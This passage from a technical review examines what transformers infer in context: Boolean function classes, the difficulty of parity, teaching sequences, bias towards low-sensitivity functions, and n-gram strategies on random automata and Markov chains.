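| Conjunctions | 28 | 70 | 69.9 | 81.3 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Three-term DNF | 28 | 100 | 55.6 | 80.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| Majority | 28 | 100 | 55.5 | 67.8 | 84.0 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Threshold functions | 28 | 70 | 50.5 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 85.3 |
| Parity-(10,2) | 10 | 140 | 50.6 | 81.7 | 100.0 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 53.7 |
| Parity-(20,3) | 20 | 140 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 47.6 | 49.1 |
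| Parity-20 | 20 | 140 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 51.1 | 50.6 |

Disjunctions and three-clause CNF gave almost the same results as conjunctions and three-term DNF. LSTMs and Hyena roughly matched the transformer on every class in the table, so attention is not necessary for this kind of learning. The transformer was clearly better only on a separate task, in which the correct label was that of the most similar earlier input. It scored 100%, Hyena 85.5% and the LSTM 79.1%.

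The 91.5% accuracy on majority functions falls short of what is possible, because the examples contain enough information for almost perfect predictions. For example, adding a ninth bit to a majority of eight changes the output on about 14% of inputs, so the chance that none of 99 random examples shows the difference is less than one in a million.

The size of a class does not explain its difficulty. There are about 23 trillion conjunctions of 28 bits, and the transformer learned to infer them almost perfectly from only 4,096 different training prompts. Parity-(10,2) contains only 45 functions, and the transformer barely did better than guessing. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that difficulty was more closely related to the average correlation between two functions of a class on random inputs, which is high for conjunctions and almost zero for parities. But the correlation is also almost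 zero for threshold functions, and the transformer reached 85% accuracy on those.

### Difficulty is not preference

These scores show that some classes are harder than others for a transformer to learn to infer. But they come from the end of a long prompt, where the examples have usually ruled out all but one function, so they do not show which function a trained model favours when several fit.

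A test of preference for simpler functions would need a shorter prompt. Suppose a conjunction gives 1 on two examples, and the third bit is 0 in both. The conjunction may include NOT $x_3$, or the zeros may be a coincidence. If the query is a copy of one example with the third bit changed to 1, the conjunction with NOT $x_3$ gives 0 and the shorter one without it gives 1.

The Bayes-optimal answer depends on how the experimenters choose the inputs. In the training tasks, a bit is irrelevant with probability 0.7 and appears with NOT with probability 0.15. If all inputs are random, the two examples do not change these odds, and the shorter conjunction has a probability of 82%. But the experimenters produced most of the positive examples by setting the relevant bits to the required values. In those examples, a bit that appears with NOT is always 0, while an irrelevant bit is 0 in both only a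 quarter of the time. This lowers the probability of the shorter conjunction to 54%, and a third such example lowers it to 37%. A transformer that favoured the longer conjunction after three such examples would be giving the Bayes-optimal answer for its training tasks.

In another experiment, a transformer trained on threshold functions scored over 90% on conjunctions, higher than on the class it trained on. Conjunctions are also threshold functions, but usually with a higher cutoff than any in its training. The result doesn't show a preference for simple functions, because the examples came from conjunctions and a good learner had to follow them. The conjunction test was also easier, since always giving the same answer scores about 70% on it.

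### Parity with more than enough examples

A parity prompt is a set of linear equations modulo 2, in which $1+1=0$. Let $s_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ belongs to the parity and 0 if it does not. With three bits, the examples 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1 and 111 with label 0 give

$$s_1+s_2=1,\qquad s_2+s_3=1,\qquad s_1+s_2+s_3=0 .$$

Subtracting the first equation from the third leaves $s_3=1$, and the other equations then give $s_2=0$ and $s_1=1$. The function is the parity of the first and third bits. This method, Gaussian elimination, needs about as many examples as there are bits, as *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) notes. Parity-20 has about a million functions, and each random example rules out half of the wrong ones on average. The prompts had 139 examples, and after 30, the expected number of wrong functions that still fit is 0.001.

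A model could solve Parity-(10,2) without algebra by storing all 45 functions and crossing off those that contradict an example. After ten examples, an average of only 0.04 wrong functions would remain. The training functions came from the full set of 45, so the model did not have to generalise to new ones. The feedforward network scored 100% with the same number of examples as the transformer had in its prompt.

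The architecture can do much better than 53.7%. Copying the label of the most similar example scores 81.7% on this class, and a transformer can learn to do that perfectly when its training task requires it. Training on parity did not reach that accuracy. The gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, fell almost to zero within a few steps and stayed there. Bhattamishra and colleagues left the reason open, and proposed explanations involve the high average sensitivity of parities, among other properties.

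Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* why accuracy on Parity-(10,2) settles slightly above 50%. If five of the ten bits are 1, then 25 of the 45 possible pairs contain exactly one 1, so 1 is the better guess before seeing any examples. Guessing the more likely label for each input is right 55.5% of the time. The models' outputs closely matched these guesses while training made no progress. The models had therefore learned which class the prompt came from but did not use the examples to find the function.

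### Teaching sequences

Random examples contain a lot of redundant information. A teaching sequence is a set of examples that only one function in the class fits, and Bhattamishra and colleagues used the shortest possible ones. A conjunction with $k$ conditions needs $k+2$ examples. For "$x_2$ AND NOT $x_3$" on four bits, they are:

| Input | Label | What the example adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0100 | 1 | Both conditions hold, and all other bits are 0 |
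| 1101 | 1 | Both conditions hold, and all other bits are 1, so the other bits are irrelevant |
| 0000 | 0 | Only the condition on $x_2$ fails, so it is necessary |
| 0110 | 0 | Only the condition on $x_3$ fails, so it is necessary |

For a parity of $k$ bits, with $k$ known, the sequence consists of $k$ inputs, each with a single 1 at one of the relevant bits.

When every training prompt started with a teaching sequence, transformers predicted all later labels almost perfectly for conjunctions, disjunctions, DNF, CNF and sparse parities (parities of a few bits). A transformer can therefore compute a sparse parity once the relevant bits can be identified from the prompt, but it failed to learn how to find those bits from random examples.

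A model trained on ordinary conjunction prompts did not benefit from teaching sequences and still needed more examples. Only one conjunction fits a complete teaching sequence, so the model had not learned exact Bayesian inference for all prompts. It also had not learned the textbook method for conjunctions, which keeps every condition that holds in all positive examples and would have found the function after the first two. Teaching sequences almost never occur among random examples, so training could rarely correct the model's errors on them.

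Conversely, a model trained only with teaching sequences did badly on ordinary prompts. Bhattamishra and colleagues then trained one transformer on an equal mix of the two kinds of prompt. It learned from teaching sequences as fast as the model trained only on those, and it did as well as the ordinary model on ordinary prompts. One network thus held two learning procedures and used the prompt to select the right one. This resembles the choice between Markov orders, except that here both procedures infer functions from the same class.

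### Parity after 2023

Later work has partly overturned the negative result for parity. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) first confirmed the result for larger models. Transformers with up to 24 layers still did no better than chance on Parity-(10,2) after a million training steps. But Mamba, a network with a fixed-size memory, learned the task with only two layers, and a transformer with a single Mamba block in front learned it almost as efficiently. Park and colleagues suspect that the hybrid succeeds because the convolution in this block combines neighbouring positions before attention operates. All these networks were trained on the same tasks, so here the architecture determined whether a model learned to infer parities.

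Kim and colleagues got an ordinary transformer to learn sparse parities by changing the training tasks instead. They mixed parities with other classes, such as linear and quadratic regression, and kept the total number of prompts per step constant. The table gives the average number of training steps before the model started to improve on ten-bit parities.

| Classes in the training mix | Parity of two bits | Parity of three bits |
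|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1,000,000 | more than 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 26,500 | 60,300 |
| 3 | 6,600 | 9,600 |
| 6 | 2,300 | 3,200 |

Once a model had started to improve, it usually needed only a few thousand more steps to become almost perfect. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because the classes share some component that is hard to learn from any one of them. As evidence, they switched a model from one class to another just as it began to improve, and it then learned the second class faster. They could not identify the shared component. Training the model first to look up earlier items in the prompt did not have the same effect.

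So a transformer's failure to learn a class when trained on it alone does not show that it cannot learn the class. But a transformer that learns parity may not have learned a general method, because this setting has only 45 parities of two bits and 120 of three bits, and a network could store them all. Transformers are also unreliable at learning sparse parity in ordinary in-weights training. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports that they learn it on short inputs, but that at most one of 25 training runs succeeded at each length from 64 bits up.

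Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, tested a transformer on parities left out of its training. With ordinary labels, its accuracy on these new functions stayed close to chance, however many others it had trained on. They then replaced each label with a chain of thought, a written series of intermediate steps. For the parity of bits 1, 3 and 4 on the input 10110, the steps are 1, 0 and 1, which are the parities of the first relevant bit, the first two, and all three.

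With these steps, training on 122 functions was enough for over 95% accuracy on new parities over 15-bit inputs. The number of training functions needed stayed about the same whether three or seven bits were relevant, although there are 6,435 possible parities with seven relevant bits. The transformers could therefore infer new functions from a prompt, even though they failed at ordinary parity.

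But the steps also make the problem easier by adding information to the examples. The first step is a copy of the first relevant bit, so the model only has to find the position that always matches it. Each later step depends on the previous step and one more bit. *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the Otherwise Unlearnable* proves that, for a certain family of learning algorithms, such a chain makes a task only as hard as its hardest step. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how training can make a transformer carry out the steps internally instead of writing them.

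The model also generalized less from the steps than its overall accuracy suggests. When Abedsoltan and colleagues removed every training function whose second relevant bit was bit 5, accuracy on those functions fell to 45.6%, although bit 5 had appeared elsewhere in the order during training. When they removed every function that contained both bit 4 and bit 6, accuracy on the missing functions was 96.2%. The model could combine familiar steps in new ways but could not use a familiar bit at a new step.

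Large pretrained language models can now solve much longer parities, mainly by writing programs. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave models 200 labelled strings of 100 bits. The table shows the percentage accuracy of GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025. For the last column, the model proposed up to five Python programs based on half the examples, and the researchers kept the program with the fewest errors on the other half.

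| Bits in the parity | Direct answer, no tools | Direct answer, with tools | Best of five programs, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 82 | 99 | 100 |
| The first 50 | 66 | 88 | 100 |
| 3 random bits | 47 | 75 | 100 |
| 10 random bits | 47 | 79 | 100 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached 100% on all four by writing programs, although its direct answers were close to chance. Without tools, GPT-5-Thinking did best on the parity of all 100 bits (average sensitivity 100) and was at chance on parities of three random bits (average sensitivity 3). This is probably because the parity of all bits is a familiar rule that the model only has to recognise, whereas for a three-bit parity it has to find the right three bits among 161,700 possible combinations.

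## Does the bias towards low-sensitivity functions reach in-context learning?

Transformers have trouble inferring parity from a prompt, and parity has the highest average sensitivity of any Boolean function. In ordinary training, transformers tend to avoid sensitive functions in general. Experiments have documented this bias, and several theorems partly explain it. The same networks might also favour low-sensitivity functions in context, but there is very little direct evidence on this.

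### The bias in ordinary training

In their paper on simplicity bias, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until the networks reproduced every label. About a trillion other strings had no label, so the data didn't determine what the networks should output for them. Both architectures started with functions of low sensitivity and moved to more sensitive ones as they fitted more labels. The transformers ended at a much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

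Transformers also have this bias before any training. For a typical Boolean function, flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output half the time. When Bhattamishra and colleagues drew a transformer's weights uniformly at random between −10 and 10, its output usually changed far less often, and less often than an LSTM's. With the smaller random weights standard in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was still somewhat lower. If training resembled a random search for weights that fit the data, it would therefore tend to find low-sensitivity functions.

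Functions with low sensitivity often depend on few inputs, but they don't have to. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a single attention layer on sequences that contained two clues to the label, either of which was enough to predict it. One clue was a particular token. The other was the majority among many tokens, some of which pointed to the right label and some to the wrong one. They measured sensitivity as the average share of positions at which a random replacement token would change the answer.

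| Special token appears | Majority clue | Sensitivity using the special token | Sensitivity using the majority | Clue the model used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 to 2 | 0 | 0.29 | Special token |
| Once | 12 to 5 | 0.03 | 0 | Majority |

In both cases the model could have relied on the special token alone, but did so only when that gave the less sensitive function. Vasudeva and colleagues also report that transformers have lower sensitivity than several other architectures on images and than LSTMs on text.

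### Sensitive functions need precise weights

Transformers can compute parity, but training rarely finds the solutions, so the bias is not simply a limit on what transformers can compute. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows at most about as fast as $\sqrt n$ for inputs of $n$ bits, apart from logarithmic factors. Parity has an average sensitivity of $n$, so one layer is not enough. Two layers can be enough, and the paper gives a four-layer transformer that computes parity at every length under fairly realistic assumptions.

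Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute this to how precise the weights must be. Attention averages information over positions, so flipping one of $n$ bits usually changes the result by an amount proportional to $1/n$. A transformer can turn such a small change into a different answer by using layer normalisation, which divides the activations at each position by their standard deviation. This magnifies small differences when the standard deviation is tiny.

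In a simplified example with 1,000 bits written as −1 and +1, flipping one bit changes their average by 0.002. To turn this into a change of 1, the network must multiply it by 500, which requires its internal numbers to have a standard deviation of about 0.002. If a small random change to the weights shifts each of these numbers by about 0.05, their standard deviation rises to about 0.05, the multiplier falls to 20, and flipping the bit changes the output by only 0.04. In a wide network, random shifts are very unlikely to leave all the numbers almost equal, so nearly any change to the weights destroys the magnification.

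Hahn and Rofin prove a general version of this argument for several layers. Their measure of sharpness, $S_{\rho,n}$, is the average squared change in the output when the weights move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction. For a transformer that computes a Boolean function $f$ with outputs −1 and +1, and whose width is large enough relative to its depth,

$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty}S_{\rho,n}\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{s_n(f)}{n}-\delta .$$

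Here $s_n(f)$ is the average sensitivity at length $n$, and $\delta$ shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. The fraction $s_n(f)/n$ is the share of neighbouring inputs, meaning inputs that differ in one bit, on which $f$ gives different answers. After a small change to the weights, the network gives nearly the same output $c$ to both neighbours. If the original outputs were +1 and −1, the average squared change is

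$$\frac{(1-c)^2+(-1-c)^2}{2}=1+c^2\ge 1 .$$

Flipping any one bit of an input changes its parity, so the bound for parity is close to 1. For majority, the bound goes to zero as inputs get longer, because flipping a bit changes the majority in about 8% of cases at 101 bits and 0.8% at 10,001 bits. A solution that computes parity on long inputs therefore lies at a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply.

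The theorem concerns the limit of very long inputs, but the effect already appears at short ones. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for majority, copying the first bit and averaging the bits. In another experiment, they trained transformers on part of the 1,024 input-output pairs of a random ten-bit function. The function the transformers learned was less sensitive than the original. New transformers trained on all the pairs of the learned function also had flatter minima than those trained on all the pairs of the original.

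None of this proves that training avoids sensitive functions, because the theorem describes only the shape of the loss and not the path that training takes. That conclusion also requires gradient descent to tend to find flat minima, for which there is evidence. In addition, the theorem is stated for encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, while most in-context experiments use decoders, in which each position attends only to earlier ones.

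Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, start from that assumption and derive an upper bound on the error for new inputs. They write the target function as a weighted sum of $\omega$ parities of $D$ bits each and construct a transformer that computes it. Its sharpness grows at most in proportion to $\omega D^3$, so doubling $D$ multiplies this limit by eight. The error bound then applies to any trained network with smaller weights and a flatter minimum than the constructed one. For ten parities of two bits each on 20-bit inputs, the error bound becomes meaningful at about 8,000 training examples if one measures part of the sharpness instead of bounding it mathematically. The purely mathematical version needs about two billion examples, although only about a million different inputs exist.

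### When theory excludes a function that transformers learn

Average sensitivity does not fully determine which functions are hard. Kövér and colleagues instead study the number of inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many such inputs once the inputs are long enough, and that in a sufficiently wide network their number grows at least as a power of the input length. A random Boolean function has only about a 63% chance of having even one, so the result does not simply reflect how common such functions are.

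Parity has no such inputs, so weights that compute it at all lengths have probability zero. The same is true of copying the first bit, a function that Kövér and colleagues call FIRST. Its average sensitivity is only 1, but flipping the first bit always changes its output. Majority has very many inputs on which no single-bit flip changes the output, so the theorem does not exclude it.

In practice, transformers learn FIRST easily. Every model that Kövér and colleagues trained on FIRST or majority learned its function perfectly at a length of 100 bits. Of the three functions, their models failed only on parity.

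The theorem and the experiment are compatible, because a probability that shrinks to zero as inputs get longer can still be positive at any fixed length. A network that answers correctly and with some confidence on all 100-bit strings will still do so after a small enough change to its weights, so such weights have a positive probability, however small. The proof gives no practical estimate of the length at which FIRST becomes hard, so it cannot be used to predict which simple functions a transformer will fail to learn from short inputs.

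### When the bias causes errors

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers can recover a function from corrupted inputs. They computed each label from the true input, then randomly flipped some of the input bits before training. They evaluated the transformers on uncorrupted inputs.

This kind of noise can make a simpler function the better predictor. Suppose the label is 1 only if three bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 0.3. When the network receives 111, the true input was 111 with probability $0.7^3$, or 34%. The best predictor is therefore the constant function 0. If the label is instead the parity of the three bits, it matches the parity of the corrupted bits 53% of the time, so parity remains the best predictor.

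Transformers did recover parities of a few bits and majorities of an odd number of bits, for which the best predictor on corrupted inputs is the original function. But on 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits, they usually failed to recover the original, even though their accuracy on corrupted inputs was nearly optimal. The best predictor on corrupted inputs was never more sensitive than the original for these functions. The failures alone therefore do not show a bias towards low sensitivity, because a network that only minimised its loss would make the same mistakes.

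To separate the two causes, Peters and colleagues chose a function that had a much less sensitive competitor, with both almost equally accurate on corrupted inputs. The transformers learned the competitor. They learned the original function when an extra term in the loss rewarded sensitivity, but only if the reward had about the right strength. LSTMs also failed to learn the original function, but they memorised the training data instead. The transformers' own preference for low sensitivity thus determined which function they learned when the data barely distinguished the two.

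Paren's (2026) comparison of transformers with plain feedforward networks, in *Sometimes less is more*, also suggests this. Paren trained both on parities with some wrong labels. The transformers handled the noise better, while the feedforward networks handled parities of many bits better and improved more with additional data. The comparison is rough because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings.

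### The inferred function and the whole prompt

All these results describe how a network's output depends on its entire input, which for an in-context learner is the whole prompt, including the examples. An in-context learner's predictions therefore have two kinds of sensitivity. The first is the average sensitivity of the function it infers from the examples, measured by keeping the examples fixed and varying only the query. The second is the sensitivity of the map from prompts to predictions, where any part of the prompt may vary.

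Parity shows how different the two can be. Suppose the candidate functions are the parities of any subset of three bits, and the prompt contains the examples 110, 011 and 111, labelled 1, 0 and 1. The only parity that fits is the first bit on its own, so the answer for the query 100 is 1. The table shows what happens if one label changes.

| Change to the prompt | Function that now fits | Its average sensitivity | Answer to 100 |
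|---|---|---|---|
| None | First bit | 1 | 1 |
| 110 gets the label 0 | Parity of all three bits | 3 | 1 |
| 011 gets the label 1 | Second bit | 1 | 0 |
| 111 gets the label 0 | Parity of the second and third bits | 2 | 0 |

The original function is as simple as a non-constant function can be, and only the first of the query's three bits affects the answer. Yet each changed label leads to a different function, and two of the three changes reverse the answer.

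The same holds for longer inputs. If the prompt has $n$ independent examples of $n$ bits, the query is the sum, modulo 2, of exactly one subset $J$ of the example inputs. The predicted label is then the sum of the corresponding labels:

$$x=\sum_{j\in J}x_j \pmod 2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x)=\sum_{j\in J}y_j \pmod 2 .$$

In the example, 100 is the sum of 011 and 111, so only their labels matter. For a random query, $J$ contains half of the examples on average. With 20 bits and 20 examples, changing any one of about ten labels reverses the answer, whether the inferred function copies one bit or takes the parity of all 20. Flipping a bit of the query, by contrast, changes the answer only if that bit belongs to the inferred parity. (If there are more examples than necessary, a changed label usually leaves no parity that fits, and a learner that tolerates errors could ignore it.)

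Conversely, suppose a model ignores its examples and always returns the parity of a 20-bit query. The function it applies is as sensitive as possible. But a prompt with 139 examples contains 2,939 bits, counting the labels, and only the 20 bits of the query affect the answer. That is 0.7% of the prompt, and the share approaches zero as the prompt gets longer. Hahn and Rofin's bound therefore does not imply a sharp minimum for such a model.

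The way in-context experiments present their data weakens the connection further. The proof depends on attention diluting each bit among many others. In the standard recipe, though, each input enters the network as a single vector at one position, and the network predicts at the query's position. The query's bits therefore reach the output directly, without this dilution, so the proof gives no reason to expect low sensitivity to the query.

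The bias might instead affect which inference procedure a transformer learns, because training on prompts is ordinary training of one large function. If so, procedures in which changing a single label can reverse the answer should be harder to learn than procedures in which no single example matters much. Ordinary transformers score near chance on parity prompts, which is consistent with this, although training on a mixture of tasks can overcome the failure. A procedure that is insensitive to its examples can still return a sensitive function, as the model that always computes parity does.

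The closest evidence from in-context experiments also suggests that the bias does not simply transfer. Hahn and Rofin compare the low-sensitivity bias to other networks' bias towards low frequencies, but Panwar and colleagues' transformers were biased towards high frequencies when those were more common in their training functions.

### Existing measurements

A short literature search found no study that measures the average sensitivity of functions inferred in context. The nearest is *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), which gave six pretrained language models 128 labelled points that a straight line could separate, then kept these examples fixed and recorded the predicted label for queries across the plane. The boundaries between the two labels were irregular for all six models, although accuracy rose with the number of examples. This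 is evidence against a strong preference for smooth functions. But these models read numbers as text, and nobody knows which tasks their training data contained, so the result may not apply to transformers trained on Boolean functions.

Most other work on the "sensitivity" of in-context learning is about the whole prompt. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-context Learning*, changed prompts in several ways and found that the predictions that changed as a result were less likely to be correct. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) changed only the inputs of the examples, keeping the examples valid for the same task, and still found worse predictions. *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) replaced the entire set of examples and measured how far the predicted probabilities for a fixed query shifted, using 50 pairs of example sets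 for each of 200 queries. None of these measurements shows whether the function inferred from any one prompt is simple.

### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive test would train a transformer on simple and sensitive functions equally often, then give it examples that fit both a simple function and a sensitive one. Parity can be used to balance the two kinds exactly. For any function $f$ of $n$ bits, define a partner that gives the same output as $f$ when the input has an even number of ones and the opposite output when the number is odd. Flipping a bit always changes whether the number of ones is even, so the partner's output changes exactly when the output of $f$ does not. If $f$ has average sensitivity $s(f)$, its partner therefore has average sensitivity $n-s(f)$.

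With six bits, the partner of copying the first bit is the parity of the other five, so the sensitivities are 1 and 5. The two functions agree on every input with an even number of ones:

| Input | First bit | Parity of the other five bits |
|---|---|---|
| 110000 (example) | 1 | 1 |
| 001100 (example) | 0 | 0 |
| 101000 (example) | 1 | 1 |
| 100000 (query) | 1 | 0 |
| 010000 (query) | 0 | 1 |

Each training task would use a function drawn from some ordinary class or, half the time, its partner, which gives the same answer on inputs with an even number of ones and the opposite answer on inputs with an odd number. If all the examples in a prompt have an even number of ones and the query has an odd number, a function and its partner fit the examples equally well but give opposite answers to the query. The Bayes-optimal probability of a 1 is then exactly 0.5, however many examples there are.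 If the transformer gave the less sensitive function's answer an average probability of 0.7, the extra 0.2 could not come from the training tasks.

A fully trained model should be close to 0.5 on ambiguous prompts that were included in training, since the loss penalises any other answer. One version of the training data would therefore have to leave these prompts out. Selecting them for removal by their inputs alone would not favour either partner. If a model showed a preference only when trained on this version, the preference would be a real bias, but one that suitable training removes.

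The model must also predict well for both partners on ordinary prompts. Otherwise, a low-sensitivity answer might only mean that the model had not learned the sensitive functions. As a control, one could use the parity of three of the six bits. Its partner is the parity of the other three, which has the same sensitivity, so a preference for low sensitivity should not favor either function.

Getting the model's predictions on all 64 possible queries for each set of examples would directly give the average sensitivity of the function it infers. Changing the examples' labels one at a time would measure how sensitive its predictions are to the rest of the prompt. Training LSTMs on the same tasks would show whether any preference for low sensitivity is specific to transformers, as the results from ordinary training suggest.

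Copying one bit has lower sensitivity than a five-bit parity, but it also depends on fewer bits, so either difference could explain a preference for it. Testing the majority of five bits would help to separate these explanations. The majority has an average sensitivity of about 1.9, compared with about 4.1 for its partner, which depends on all six bits. Since the two functions depend on almost the same number of bits, a transformer that strongly favoured the majority would probably be responding to sensitivity.

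## What do transformers infer from strings of an unknown formal language?

In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of symbols before it. A formal language is a set of strings that obey certain rules, and those rules can involve symbols further back. To test whether transformers infer such rules in context, researchers fill each prompt with strings from a newly generated language and train the model to predict every next symbol. A model that has inferred the language should assign probability only to symbols that can legally continue the string. But a model may also predict quite well from simpler statistics, such as which symbols usually followed the last two.

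### Automata and n-gram counts

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states. Each symbol it produces moves it from one state to another, and its current state determines which symbols can come next. Here is a small one that starts in state 1:

| State | Possible symbols |
|---|---|
| 1 | a (moves to state 2) or c (moves to state 3) |
| 2 | a (moves to state 3) |
| 3 | b (moves to state 1) |

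This automaton can produce the string aabcbaa, which leaves it in state 3, so the next symbol must be b. A model that does not know the automaton can still make a prediction by counting which symbols came next earlier in the string. The symbol after an a was a twice and b once, so bigram counts favour a, which the automaton does not allow here. The pair aa has occurred once before, and b followed it, so trigram counts give the right answer.

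A learner that knew the automaton would still have an advantage. Both aa and c lead to state 3, so it could combine what followed aa with what followed c, giving it two observations instead of one. Trigram counts keep the two contexts separate. For some automata, no fixed number of preceding symbols is enough to determine which symbols are legal next, for instance if c is legal only after an even number of a's.

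### Transformers on random automata

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used thousands of randomly generated automata with 4 to 12 states and 4 to 18 symbols. Each state allowed one to four symbols, all equally likely and each leading to a different state. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings of up to 50 symbols from a single automaton, and none of the test automata appeared in training.

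The researchers compared ten architectures by how often a model's most probable symbol was legal and by the total variation distance between the predicted and true probabilities. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Transformers clearly outperformed the recurrent and convolutional networks at every training set size. Most of the other networks did worse than simple n-gram counting unless they had a very large training set. On Boolean functions, by contrast, LSTMs and Hyena roughly matched the transformer. Nearly all the networks learned a pure look-up task from 5,000 examples, so the ability to look up earlier symbols does not explain the gap. No architecture succeeded with only one layer.

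### Heads that count n-grams

To see how a transformer solves the task, Akyürek and colleagues examined a model with eight layers and one attention head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the preceding symbol, which gave later layers access to the last two symbols. The head in layer 5 then attended to whatever had followed the same pair earlier in the prompt. If the prompt ended in nh, it attended to the symbols after every earlier nh. They call this an n-gram head. It extends the induction head, a well-known circuit that matches only the latest symbol.

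A model that had inferred the automaton would be expected to attend to symbols produced from the same state. The head did not seem to do this. The predictions of a 12-layer transformer were also closer to n-gram estimates than to those of an automaton, as the average distances over the first 100 symbols show:

| Predictor | Distance from the 12-layer transformer |
|---|---|
| Small network that combines n-gram frequencies | 0.16 |
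| Trigram counts | 0.21 |
| Automaton fitted to the prompt | 0.31 |
| True language | 0.36 |

The small network in the first row receives only how often each symbol follows the last two symbols, follows the last one, and occurs overall, and it learns how to combine these frequencies. A two-layer transformer's predictions were closer to bigram counts (0.20) than to trigram counts (0.25), so the shallower model used a shorter context.

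If transformers are good at this task because of n-gram heads, adding such heads should help other networks. Akyürek and colleagues built fixed n-gram heads into RetNet and GLA, two architectures with a fixed-size memory, and trained all models on 2,500 prompts. The table gives each model's distance from the true language.

| Number of symbols the added heads match | RetNet | GLA |
|---|---|---|
| No added heads | 0.392 | 0.624 |
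| 1 | 0.310 | 0.302 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.229 | 0.211 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.217 | 0.207 |

With all three heads, both networks came close to the ordinary transformer's 0.203, and their top prediction was legal slightly more often. The heads also helped with ordinary text, reducing the perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next word) of a transformer with 340 million weights from 16.96 to 15.82.

### Short contexts in place of the automaton

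The transformer thus relies mainly on short-context statistics, whereas a complete solution would reconstruct the automaton. Calling this a preference for simplicity would require knowing what the Bayes-optimal predictor does, and no efficient algorithm for computing that predictor is known. Distance from the true language is a poor substitute, because any predictor that still has to infer the language will be far from it early in a prompt. The fitted automaton also differs from the Bayes-optimal predictor, because it uses the single set of probabilities that best fits the prompt instead of averaging over the possible automata.

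Using short contexts also loses less information here than one might expect, because the last two symbols usually identify the automaton's state. An automaton of average size has 8 states, 20 transitions and 11 symbols. By a rough calculation, on average 1.6 other transitions could have produced the last symbol, but only about 0.3 other paths to a different state could have produced the last two. The main disadvantage of trigram counts is therefore that they don't combine contexts that lead to the same state. Automata whose next symbol depends on much earlier symbols would better test whether transformers prefer short contexts.

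The transformers' internal activations did contain some information about the automaton. Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks to tell from these activations whether the automaton was in the same state at two positions in a prompt, and this worked better for transformers than for the other architectures. But this does not show that the transformer uses the information, and the last two symbols alone reveal a good deal about the state.

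### Simpler statistics come first in training

For Markov chains, the best predictor is known, so one can watch a model approach it during training. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on chains with two or three symbols, using a new random transition table for each sequence. Suppose that symbol $i$ has had $N_i$ successors so far, of which $c_{ij}$ were symbol $j$. With $k$ symbols in the alphabet, the best estimate of the probability that $j$ follows $i$ is very nearly

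$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}.$$

If b has followed a three times and c has followed it once, the probabilities after the next a are 4/7 for b, 2/7 for c and 1/7 for a.

The models reached this solution in stages. They first gave every symbol the same probability, then predicted from unigram counts, which record only how often each symbol has occurred in the prompt. After a long plateau, they switched abruptly to bigram counts and came close to the optimal loss. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, the models used unigram counts, then bigram counts, and finally trigram counts.

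Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the unigram stage delays the final solution rather than being a useful step towards it. They trained models on chains in which symbol frequencies carry no information. With two symbols, for example, a chain that switches with the same probability from either one spends half its time on each. Models trained on such chains learned bigram counts much faster and without the long plateau, even when the researchers tested them on the original chains.

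A mathematical analysis of a simplified two-layer model suggests why. To count bigrams, the first layer must look one position back and the second must match equal symbols. At the start of training, the second layer receives a useful signal, but the first is pushed to look at the current position instead of the previous one. Until the second layer has learned to match symbols, the two layers together effectively count unigrams. Edelman and colleagues believe something similar happens in full transformers.

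This bias towards simple procedures occurs during in-weights learning, and in these experiments it was temporary. It would affect the finished model only if training stopped too early or the network were too small, as with Deora and colleagues' small transformers, which learned bigrams but not tetragrams. The models also had an unlimited supply of chains, as *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, so they had no fixed list to memorise.

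### Backing off to shorter contexts

Longer contexts are more informative, but their counts rest on fewer observations. Designers of early language models faced the same problem and developed several methods of smoothing:

- **Add-constant smoothing** adds a fixed number to every count, as in the formula above.
- **Katz back-off** uses the longest context that has occurred before and turns to a shorter one only if it has not.
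- **Jelinek–Mercer smoothing** always mixes the predictions from contexts of every length, with fixed weights.

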